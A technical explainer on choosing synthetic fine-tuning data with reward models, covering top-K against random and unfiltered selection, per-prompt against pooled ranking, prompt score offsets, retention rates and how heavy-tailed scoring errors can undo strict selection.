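# Selecting synthetic training data with reward models: top-ranked, random and unfiltered sets compared

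## Model-generated training data and the reward models that score it

Developers train large language models in two broad phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, it learns to answer questions, follow instructions and write working code. The simplest post-training method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further to reproduce given responses. Those responses can come from people or from another model, and examples written by a model are called synthetic data. In *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert calls synthetic data the dominant approach to building fine-tuning datasets.

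A model can write thousands of answers cheaply, but their quality varies. So developers often generate more examples than they intend to use, score them with a reward model, and fine-tune on the best-scored ones. A reward model is trained on human or AI judgements to give a numerical score to a prompt and response. Most papers call this procedure rejection sampling. *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes it as very widely used but badly documented, with no standard implementation and no agreed explanation of why it works so well. It is fair to ask whether the scoring adds anything, because a developer could also get a small dataset by discarding seven in eight answers at random, without paying for a reward model.

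### From prompts to a fine-tuned model

The procedure has four steps, illustrated here with one prompt from Lambert's slides: "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence."

First, the developer chooses the prompts. Reusing the ones from an earlier round of fine-tuning is easiest, though Lambert warns that this can cause some overfitting. Second, the model generates N responses to each prompt, with enough randomness in the sampling that the responses differ. Lambert suggests a temperature (the setting that controls this randomness) of 0.7 to 1.0, and 10 to 30 responses or more, since with too few the selection gets noisy. Third, the reward model scores every response. With N = 4 and some made-up scores, the result might look like this:

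| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| A. One sentence: air molecules scatter blue light more than red | 2.1 |
| B. One sentence: something about light and the atmosphere, "basically physics" | 0.6 |
| C. One sentence: the sky reflects the oceans | −0.4 |
| D. The correct account, spread over five sentences | 1.4 |

These four responses and the responses to all the other prompts form the candidate pool, which is the set of all generated examples before selection. If the rule is to keep one response per prompt, the developer keeps A and discards the other three. Fourth, the developer fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, using the usual supervised fine-tuning loss.

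Training doesn't use the scores after that point, so the reward model affects only which examples are included. If the rule had kept both A and D, they would count equally in training despite the gap in their scores. B and C aren't used, even as examples of what to avoid.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

Reward models are usually trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt. An annotator, human or AI, picks the better response in each pair. The better one is called the chosen response and the other the rejected response.

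To turn such choices into scores, developers borrow a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge picks item i over item j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). A neural network naturally outputs numbers that may be negative, so one writes the strength as e^r, where r is the score. Dividing top and bottom by the chosen response's strength leaves

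$$P(\text{chosen preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{chosen} - r_{rejected})}} = \sigma(r_{chosen} - r_{rejected})$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the reward model's weights so that the annotators' actual choices come out as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{chosen} - r_{rejected})$$

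For A and B the gap is 2.1 − 0.6 = 1.5. The sigmoid of 1.5 gives the annotator's choice a probability of about 0.82, so the loss is −ln(0.82), or about 0.20. If the reward model had swapped the two scores, the probability would have been 0.18 and the loss 1.70. The correction to the scores is proportional to one minus this probability, so the wrong ordering produces a correction about four and a half times as large as the right ordering does.

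The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and a score of 2.1 has no meaning by itself. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, scores may not be comparable between prompts.

A reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer, which outputs a single number after the last token of the response. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its enterprise model, describes training one first on about 4 million samples that Cohere considered lower in quality, relabelled by an ensemble of reward models, and then on about 350,000 better ones. Cohere used soft labels, with 0.999 instead of 1 for the most trusted pairs and 0.5 for trusted ties. Performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data, which fits the common advice to stop after one. But Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained their own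 reward models for *RewardBench 2* and found that more than one pass can help, so the advice doesn't seem settled.

RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, gives a sense of how accurate they are. On most prompts, the model has to pick the one right response out of four, so guessing earns 25%. The best reward model in the table by Malik and colleagues averaged 84.1. It scored 98.4 on rejecting off-topic answers but only 66.3 on checking precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Even this model would probably make a fair number of mistakes when selecting training data, and more on some kinds of prompt than on others.

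### Ratings, grades and pass/fail checks

A reward model can also be trained by regression on ratings instead of on pairs. Annotators give each response a number, say from 1 to 5, and training minimises the squared difference between the model's output and that number. A response rated 4 with a predicted score of 2.5 adds 2.25 to the loss, regardless of the other responses to the prompt. In principle the scale has a fixed meaning, but in practice that depends on annotators using all of it. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which built a reward model for questions about research, started with 1–5 ratings and found after a quarter of the annotation that they clustered at 1 and 5. A regression on such ratings learns something close to a two-way split between good and bad.

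Meta took an intermediate approach for Llama 2, keeping the pairwise loss but subtracting a margin that grew with the strength of the annotator's preference, so that strongly preferred responses had to outscore the rejected ones by more. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements, according to Lambert.

A judging model, by contrast, is a language model that the developer prompts to assess a response in words and then write down a grade. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), for instance, prompts the model to write a set of rubrics, evaluate each response against them, and give a score from 0.0 to 10.0. That system takes its final reward from the model's internal activations just before the written score. Written grades can bunch together. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, a judge graded responses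 from 1 to 5, and the developers built 245,898 preference pairs from the highest- and lowest-graded response to each prompt. Of the winning responses, 86.5% scored between 4.9 and 5.0, partly because they were already the best answers from a very uneven pool. Ranking those winners against each other would still mean relying on hundredths of a point.

Lambert says that judging models tend to do worse than trained scorers on reward-model tests, while Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several papers for the view that judges generalise better than Bradley-Terry models. I suspect the two claims are partly about different things. Lambert means a general-purpose model with a prompt, whereas Nvidia trained its judge for the job with reinforcement learning. Both kinds appear near the top of the RewardBench 2 table.

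A verifier is any check that accepts or rejects an example, such as unit tests, an answer key or a judging model that answers yes or no. The baseline in *LightReasoner* (2025) uses the simplest kind, an answer key, and keeps a model's worked solution to a school maths problem only if the final answer matches the known one. *Marathoner* (2026) uses unit tests for long programming tasks, giving an attempt a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. It keeps 40,820 successful attempts from 53,000 tasks and fine-tunes on those.

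A verifier's results are hard to dispute, but they are only pass or fail, so they don't rank the responses. The number of responses that pass determines the size of the training set, and a developer who wants only half of them needs a second rule for choosing. Most requests that people make of a chatbot also have no answer key, so developers score those responses with reward models instead.

### Top-K, random-K and unfiltered training

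Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts and eight responses to each. The candidate pool is 8,000 responses, and the developer wants to train on K = 1,000 of them. The retention rate, the share of the pool the developer keeps, is 12.5%.

Top-K selection keeps the 1,000 examples with the highest reward-model scores. Random-K selection, the control, keeps 1,000 examples drawn at random from the same pool of 8,000. Unfiltered training uses the whole pool. The top-K and random-K sets are the same size, so a difference between the resulting models comes from the choice of examples or from luck in the draw and in training. The top-K and unfiltered sets differ in both quality and size. Developers often care about this second comparison because they already have the 8,000 examples and would use them all if they didn't filter.

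The highest-scored responses can be selected in two ways. Best-per-prompt selection keeps the highest-scored response to each prompt, so every prompt stays in the training set. Pooled selection ranks all responses to all prompts together and keeps the top K, so some prompts may appear several times and others not at all. With 1,000 prompts and K = 1,000, both methods select 1,000 examples, but the two sets usually differ.

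### Random and systematic error

A reward model's score is an estimate of quality, and it can be wrong in two ways. It helps to write it as

score = quality + b × feature + noise

where the feature is some property of the response, such as its length, that ought not to affect the score, and b measures how much it does.

The noise term is random error, meaning scoring error unrelated to any feature of the example. Malik and colleagues test for something like it with questions that have several equally good answers. If the question asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are both right, so a reward model that gives them 1.3 and 0.9 has made an error. (If it scored "red" higher on every such question, the error would no longer be random.) Random error weakens selection, but a better response still has a better chance of clearing any cut-off, so the average quality of a top-K set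 does not fall below that of a random set. In the worst case, where the scores are pure noise, top-K selection is equivalent to random selection with the extra work of scoring the examples.

Systematic error is scoring error that consistently favours or penalises a feature, such as length. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists length bias among the unexpected problems of training against a reward model. If the reward model in the blue-sky example adds one point for a long answer, response D rises from 1.4 to 2.4 and overtakes A, even though the prompt asked for one sentence. The same bias affects the other prompts, so the developer ends up fine-tuning on a thousand long answers. The errors don't average out because they all favour length, and in this case a top-K set can be worse than a random one.

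Researchers cannot detect either kind of error from the scores alone, because the scores reflect any bias in the reward model. They need an external quality label, which is a judgement of an example from a source other than the reward model that selected it, such as a human rating or an answer key.

### Origins and current use

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) traces the general idea of rejection sampling to von Neumann in 1951. When statisticians cannot sample directly from a complicated distribution, they sample from a simpler one and use a rule to discard some of the draws. In the language-model version, the current model is the simpler distribution, high-quality responses are the target, and the reward model supplies the rule. The analogy is loose because the draws kept by the statistical method follow the target distribution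 exactly, while keeping the top-scoring responses does not guarantee this.

Lambert lists WebGPT, OpenAI's browser-assisted question-answering system of 2021, and Meta's Llama 2 chat models of 2023 among the early users of this method. *RAFT* (2023), short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, turned it into a named algorithm. RAFT generates the data and fine-tunes on it in separate stages, which takes less memory than PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) used RAFT as a simple baseline on reasoning tasks and found it competitive with both PPO and GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1.

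Best-of-N sampling is closely related to rejection sampling and easily confused with it. It generates N responses to a user's request, scores them and returns the best one, without changing the model. It has to generate N responses for every request, whereas rejection sampling does its sampling once, before training. *Command A* uses "best-of-N" for a step that does end in fine-tuning, so readers need to check whether the model's weights changed afterwards to know which method a paper means.

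That step in *Command A* is a clear example of current practice. Cohere generated four candidate responses per prompt, ranked them with the reward model described above, and fine-tuned on the highest-ranked. For its multilingual data, it collected the candidates from several specialised versions of the model instead of one. The report doesn't give the number of prompts used in the fine-tuning step, and it doesn't include a training run on randomly picked responses.

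*GLM-4.5* (2025), from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, describes a multi-stage filter that removes repetitive, truncated or badly formatted samples, checks correctness where a question has an objective answer, and uses reward models for subjective questions. Tool-using examples must also reach the expected end state. The description gives no score threshold or retention rate. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), from Nvidia, gives exact thresholds for a mechanical check. For three of its sources of code-repair problems, a problem entered the fine-tuning set only if at least four of eight generated patches scored above 0.5 for similarity to the known fix.

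Papers on reward models use the same procedure to show that a new scorer is useful. *C2* (2026) sampled eight responses per prompt, picked the best with each of two reward models, and fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on each set of picks. Training on the new reward model's picks gave a win rate 2.0 points higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 (after a correction for length) and 2.2 points higher on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that use a judging model to compare answers. This result ranks the two reward models, but without a third run on randomly picked responses, it doesn't show how much either improved on chance.

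## Ranking within each prompt or across the whole pool

After scoring the candidate pool, a developer has to choose between best-per-prompt and pooled selection. Lambert gives a small example in which the two rules disagree. It has five prompts, four responses to each, and room for five examples in the training set:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
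| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Prompt 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Best-per-prompt selection takes the highest score in each row: 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Pooled selection takes the five highest scores in the whole table: 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. The two sets share four responses, but pooled selection takes a second response to prompt 3, which scored 0.7, instead of the best response to prompt 5, which scored 0.6. This leaves prompt 5 out of the pooled training set.

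The pooled set has the higher average score, 0.78 against 0.76. A pooled set can never average lower than a best-per-prompt set of the same size, because it consists of the highest-scoring answers in the pool. Whether it is the better training set depends on why the answers to prompt 5 scored low. If all four answers were bad, best-per-prompt selection adds a bad answer to the training data just to cover that prompt. If they were fine and the reward model scores answers to that kind of prompt lower, pooled selection discards a good example.

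### Why scores for different prompts may not be comparable

Bradley-Terry training does not ensure that scores for different prompts are on the same scale. Its loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding an offset c(x) to every score for a prompt x changes neither the loss nor the ranking within that prompt. The annotators' choices therefore don't determine these offsets, which can greatly change which responses rank in the top K of the whole pool.

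To see this in Lambert's table, add 0.3 to every score for prompt 5, which turns the row into 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9. Response 4 still beats Response 1 by 0.1, and best-per-prompt selection still picks the same five responses. Pooled selection now takes two responses to prompt 5 and none to prompt 1. With 0.6 added, all four responses to prompt 5 get in, even the worst of them, and only one other prompt survives:

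| Added to prompt 5 | Kept from prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

A reward model can do well on a benchmark even if its scores are offset from one prompt to another. RewardBench 2, the test by Malik and colleagues, compares responses to the same prompt, so adding any constant to all of one prompt's scores doesn't change a reward model's result. Training by regression on ratings does discourage such offsets, because they generally move the scores away from the annotators' ratings and raise the loss.

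The offsets of a real reward model may still be meaningful. The same network scores every prompt, and its scores may well be higher for prompts whose answers are better overall. Testing this requires selecting across prompts and checking the result against external quality labels.

### How well pooled selection works

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) presents a protocol for doing that. It needs a pool of N responses, an external quality label for each, and a retention rate q. A reward model scores the pool, and the protocol keeps the K = qN highest-scoring responses and reports their mean label. It also reports within-prompt accuracy, the share of same-prompt pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the labels. The expected result of random selection is the mean label of the whole pool, and sorting by the labels themselves gives the maximum.

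The main pool has 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset, with four responses each. One annotator rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept 30%, or 454 of the 1,512 responses. They used two further pools to test whether the results hold on other data: 4,000 summaries of 500 news articles, with labels for how much of the key content each summary covers, and 3,246 answers to instructions that a program can check. The main scorers were six open reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on preference pairs and three on ratings.

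On HelpSteer, random selection averages 2.83 and sorting by the labels averages 3.73, a possible gain of 0.90 points. The six reward models selected sets with means of 3.20 to 3.33, which is 0.37 to 0.50 points above random, or about 41% to 56% of the possible gain. These percentages probably understate the reward models' performance slightly. Each response had only one annotator, so some of the top ratings are too generous. Sorting by the labels selects those responses too, so even a perfect reward model would fall short of 3.73. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which Modrzejewski and Radzikowski prompted as judges, reached 3.23 and 3.26, within the range of the open reward models.

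Their results also allow a rough comparison of the two selection rules. On one half of the HelpSteer prompts, a reward model called ArmoRM reached 3.40 with pooled selection and would have averaged 3.24 with best-per-prompt selection. On the other half, ArmoRM reached 3.33 with pooled selection, and none of the nine scorers in that comparison got above 3.21 with best-per-prompt selection. Pooled selection did better even though it kept more responses (30% instead of 25%).

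### Subtracting the prompt offsets

The obvious repair for arbitrary offsets is to remove them. For each HelpSteer prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated twelve reference responses with two small models, scored them, and subtracted their mean score from the score of every candidate. Any constant c(x) cancels, and the ranking within each prompt stays as it was. The selected sets got worse for all six reward models:

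| Reward model | Learned from | Mean rating with raw scores | Change after subtraction | Selected responses replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | pairs | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | pairs | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | pairs | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% |
| ArmoRM | ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% |
| URM | ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% |
| DPA | ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% |

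The change in mean rating equals the share of responses replaced times the difference in mean rating between the responses added and those removed. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, that is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. Depending on the reward model, the third of prompts with the best-rated responses got 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 places, and the worst-rated third got 28 to 91 more. This means that much of what the subtraction removed was real information about which prompts had good responses. Surprisingly, ratings fell more on average for the reward models trained on pairs, even though that training does not constrain each prompt's offset.

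That information seems to depend on how well the responses fit their prompts. The correlation between a prompt's mean score and its mean human rating was between 0.40 and 0.58, but it fell to between −0.03 and 0.15 when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction.

Subtraction also did harm on the other pools. It lowered the share of compliant answers by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. It also lowered content coverage in the summaries for five of the six, although one of those five drops could be due to chance.

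HelpSteer favours raw scores because about a quarter of the variation in its ratings is between prompts. In its successor, HelpSteer2, almost none is, so one would expect subtraction to help. Each HelpSteer2 prompt has two responses, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used each response as the reference for the other. This reduced the share of selected responses rated lower than the other response to the same prompt from 21–27% to 10–18%, but the mean rating of the selected set still fell by 0.01 to 0.24 points. This may be partly because a single reference response is a noisy baseline.

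### Training a reward model to compare prompts

Most of the remaining room for improvement on HelpSteer lies between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated the best set possible if they kept a reward model's ranking within each prompt and changed only how many responses each prompt contributes. This would add 0.36 to 0.48 points to the six models' results and leave them about 0.04 to 0.06 short of the maximum. No real scorer could recover the whole gain, because the calculation uses the ratings to set the number of responses per prompt, but the gain is much larger than the shortfall that remains.

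One way to get at it is through the training loss. In regression on ratings, the mean squared error over the n responses to a prompt splits into two terms:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar{e})^2 + (\bar{r} - \bar{h})^2$$

Here e_j is the score of response j minus its rating, ē is the average of these errors, r̄ is the prompt's mean score and h̄ its mean rating. The sum measures errors in comparing the prompt's responses with each other. The other term measures how far the prompt's mean score is from its mean rating.

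Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer: one with the full loss, one with the mean ratings shuffled among the prompts, and one without the mean term. They tested all three on 1,123 held-out prompts, where random selection gives 2.850.

| Version | Within-prompt accuracy | Mean rating of the selected 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct means | 75.3% | 3.345 |
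| Shuffled means | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| No mean term | 76.1% | 3.226 |

The version without the mean term had the best within-prompt accuracy but selected the worst set. The differences in accuracy are small, but the version with correct means selected the best set under all five random seeds. At 0.6 billion parameters, leaving out the mean term again gave the best accuracy, but the selection was 0.095 points worse than with correct means. A developer who uses benchmark accuracy to choose a reward model for pooled selection could easily choose the wrong one.

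In a related experiment, pairwise training did even worse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one 1.7B model with the Bradley-Terry loss and another by regression on the ratings of the same HelpSteer2 pairs, then used each to select a set from the whole main HelpSteer pool. The Bradley-Terry model's set averaged 3.04 and the regression model's 3.22. When the models picked the best of four responses to each prompt, their results differed by only 0.016 points, which could be chance. So whether a model is trained on pairs or ratings seems to matter much more for selecting across the pool than for selecting the best response to each prompt.

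These results all concern the ratings of the selected examples, not the performance of models trained on them. *Poolwise* includes a preliminary fine-tuning test, in which Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a training pool to 30% twice, once with raw scores and once after subtraction. The two sets shared a little under half of their examples. A 1.7B model was trained on each set with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, and the test found no difference between the two resulting models.

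Both models won 50% to 51% of comparisons against the starting model, and neither of the two judging models preferred one over the other. The test was too weak to settle much, because neither set produced a visible improvement, which left little chance of seeing a difference between them. The judges were also unreliable. Even the more consistent one gave the same verdict on only 22% to 27% of the prompts when the two answers swapped places. The test compared two ways of scoring, so it doesn't show whether either beats a random subset.

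### Keeping everything above a fixed score

Instead of fixing K, a developer can keep every response that scores above a threshold, so that a good pool yields a large training set and a poor pool a small one. But prompt offsets affect a threshold just as they affect a pooled ranking, and a threshold set on one pool can keep a different share of another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set one to keep 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. On the other half, the same threshold kept 26% to 35%, depending on the reward model. On HelpSteer2, it kept 46% to 60% with five of the six reward models. If the developer has to reset the threshold for every new pool to get a sensible number of examples, using a threshold is not much different from choosing K.

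Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, compared a threshold with best-per-prompt selection on a small model (770 million parameters). For the threshold, they followed an earlier method, ReST, rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 and keeping responses above 0.7. For best-per-prompt selection, they followed RAFT. A larger model then compared the fine-tuned models' outputs with reference texts. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-per-prompt selection won 53.8% of these comparisons and the threshold won 34.4%. On dialogue, the figures were 25.0% and 15.6%. Liu and colleagues tested only one threshold, for one round, and the two rules may keep different numbers of examples, so the gap may mean only that 0.7 was a poor cut-off.

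### Sampling in proportion to reward

Liu and colleagues' own method has no hard cut-off. It goes through the candidates for a prompt and accepts each one with probability

$$\exp\left(\frac{r - r_{max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where r is the candidate's score and r_max is the highest score among the candidates for that prompt not yet accepted. It repeats this until it has enough responses. The developer sets β according to how far to trust the reward model. For prompt 3 in Lambert's table, the acceptance probabilities on the first pass would be:

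| Score | β = 0.05 | β = 0.5 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | under 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | under 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.89 |

As β approaches 0, only the highest-scored remaining response can be accepted, so the rule becomes top-K selection within the prompt. As β grows, the acceptance probability approaches 1 for every response, and the rule becomes random selection. At values in between, a higher score makes a response more likely to be accepted but doesn't guarantee it. The formula subtracts a maximum score taken from the same prompt, so an offset c(x) cancels here too.

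The formula comes from statistical rejection sampling. With enough candidates, the accepted responses follow a known distribution, which plain top-K selection does not guarantee. This distribution multiplies the original model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. It maximises the average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original model.

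Liu and colleagues generated 64 responses to each prompt, accepted eight, and trained on pairs of them. On the Reddit summaries they tried β at 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and 0.5 gave the best result. This is more striking because they measured it with the reward model that had selected the responses, which one would expect to favour β = 0.

A separate judging model preferred the resulting summaries to the references 71.9% of the time. That rate was 68.5% with eight unselected responses per prompt and 68.8% with all 64. Human raters compared three of the models and chose the one with reward-weighted sampling 48% of the time and the one with unselected responses 10% of the time. These results favor selection, but they come from training on pairs, where the worse response in each pair is useful as a contrast. In supervised fine-tuning, the model would learn to reproduce the weaker responses too, so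 the best β could be lower.

### How selection loses hard prompts

Pooled selection, thresholds and pass/fail checks can all remove a prompt from the training set, and hard prompts are the most likely to be lost. This can happen even if the filter judges every final answer correctly. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, examined part of MetaMathQA, whose developers had sampled the same number of solutions to every problem in the MATH training set and kept the correct ones. Of the problems at the highest difficulty level, 51.1% had no solution left. That level had the most problems in the original set but supplied only 10.5% of the solutions in the dataset.

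Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time, and gets eight attempts at each. On average it produces 7.2 correct solutions to the easy problem, and there is an 85% chance that it produces none to the hard one.

Reward models can have the same effect in a pooled ranking if responses to hard prompts score lower. Lower scores are right when the responses are worse, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found a case where they are hard to justify. They split the single-turn prompts in HelpSteer2 into a shorter and a longer half. All 17 released scorers in the test gave lower average scores to responses in the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, though human ratings hardly differed between the halves. With the more affected scorers, a pooled top K would contain too few long prompts, and the developer wouldn't notice without counting them.

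Tong and colleagues dealt with the problem by changing how many solutions they sampled. In one dataset they kept sampling until each problem had 40 correct solutions. In another they made the number of correct solutions proportional to the model's failure rate on the problem, up to 192 for the hardest, with at least one for every problem. (A cap on attempts stopped the sampling on problems that the model almost never solved.) They compared both with a dataset of the same size, about 590,000 examples, from the same generating model with equal attempts per problem. The table gives the average accuracy on six maths benchmarks after fine-tuning:

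| Model before fine-tuning | Equal attempts | Equal correct solutions | More for harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

The gain is 3 to 4.5 points for the two weaker models and about one point for the stronger ones. Tong and colleagues suspect that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these problems, so new problems would have helped them more than new solutions. Current models are stronger still and would probably need harder problems to show the effect. The method also requires a lot of computing. Sampling about 150 million solutions took Tong and colleagues the equivalent of 160 days on one Nvidia A100 chip.

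Selecting the best response to each prompt keeps every prompt in the dataset, but one response may not be enough for the hard ones. When the training set was small, guaranteeing one solution to every easy problem raised accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths, by about 8 points. Tong and colleagues also added a guaranteed solution for every hard problem to the equal-attempts dataset, which made little difference on MATH. A developer who wants a model to learn from hard prompts probably has to generate more responses to them before selecting.

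## Deciding how much of the pool to keep

A developer who has ranked the candidate pool still has to choose K, which sets how much of the pool to keep. A lower retention rate gives a training set with higher average quality but fewer examples, and if the rate is too low, the model has too little to learn from. The best rate depends on how accurate the reward model is, how many candidates there are and how long the developer plans to train.

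### How much selection raises average quality

The gain is easy to calculate if scores and quality are jointly normal, which means that both follow a bell curve and average quality rises linearly with the score. Responses that score s standard deviations above the pool's average are then better than the pool by ρσs on average. Here σ is the standard deviation of quality in the pool, and ρ is the correlation between score and quality, which is 0 if the scores are pure noise and 1 if they rank the responses perfectly.

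To keep a share p of the pool, the developer sets a cut-off z so that a share p of the scores lies above it. The average score above the cut-off is

$$\frac{1}{p}\int_z^\infty s\,\varphi(s)\,ds = \frac{\varphi(z)}{p}$$

where φ(s) is the height of the standard bell curve at s. (The integral is easy because the slope of φ at s is −sφ(s).) Multiplying by ρσ gives the gain in average quality:

$$\text{gain} = \rho\,\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{p}$$

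A random subset has the same expected quality as the pool, so this is also the expected advantage of a top-K set over a random-K set. At a retention rate of 10%, for example, z is 1.28 and φ(z) is 0.175. With ρ = 0.5, the gain is 0.5 × 0.175 / 0.1, or about 0.88 standard deviations of quality. Other rates and correlations give:

| Retention rate | Cut-off z | Gain with ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 |
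|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 1.23 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 1.87 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 1.01 | 1.68 | 2.36 |

Each further cut adds less. With ρ = 0.5, discarding 90% of the pool gains 0.88 standard deviations, discarding 90% of the remainder adds 0.46, and a third such cut adds 0.35. A better reward model can help about as much as a much stricter cut-off. Keeping 10% with ρ = 0.7 gains nearly as much as keeping 1% with ρ = 0.5 and leaves ten times as many examples.

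A correlation of about 0.5 seems realistic for open reward models. Under this formula, the share of the possible gain that a reward model achieves equals its ρ, because a perfect scorer has ρ = 1. In the HelpSteer test by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, six reward models achieved 41% to 56% of the possible gain. Ratings from 0 to 4 don't follow a bell curve, so 0.5 is only a rough estimate.

The formula assumes that responses are selected from one large pool, regardless of prompt. Keeping only the best response to each prompt gains less. If scores are normally distributed, the best of eight averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, while the top eighth of a large pool averages 1.65. The σ in the formula is also smaller, because only differences between responses to the same prompt count.

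The straight line is a stronger assumption. Quality often has a ceiling. HelpSteer's top rating is 4, so selecting with any reward model could gain at most 1.17 points over a random set, however few responses the developer kept. ρ also describes the whole pool, and the reward model may be less reliable at the top of the ranking, where all the selected examples come from.

### Large errors at the top of the ranking

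Suppose that score = quality + error, with the error independent of quality. If the error follows a bell curve, very large errors are extremely rare. If it is heavy-tailed, as large fortunes and insurance losses are, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether strict selection works at all can depend on which kind of error the score contains. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

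One of their theorems covers keeping only the responses that score above a cut-off, as top-K selection does. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the usual one) and very high quality is sufficiently rarer than very large errors, the average quality of the kept responses falls back to the average of the whole pool as the cut-off rises. This is because a response with a very high score is then almost always an ordinary one with a very large error. If the error has light tails, as a bell curve does, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the kept responses keeps growing without limit as the cut-off rises.

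A simplified case shows what this could look like at realistic retention rates. Take the pool with ρ = 0.5, and suppose that one response in a thousand gets an error so large that it goes straight to the top of the ranking, whatever its quality:

| Retention rate | Share of kept responses with the large error | Gain | Gain without large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.22 | 1.33 |
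| 0.2% | 50% | 0.84 | 1.59 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0 | 1.68 |

Keeping only the top 0.1% of the pool, as ranked by the reward model, produces a training set no better than a random one. A developer who keeps the top 10% would never notice this problem.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores for strings of random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences that would get extreme scores, and the highest score they found was 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, though Kwa and colleagues had no quality labels to measure the errors directly. Both models are small and old. A sample of 16,000 is also too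 small to show much about errors that occur once in a million responses, but that matters only to a developer who keeps a tiny share of a huge pool.

The assumption that error is independent of quality may be the bigger weakness. Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate it, and they give an example where the violation spoils selection even though the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. In the example, quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly right, but it adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 to the score of every response within one standard deviation of average quality.

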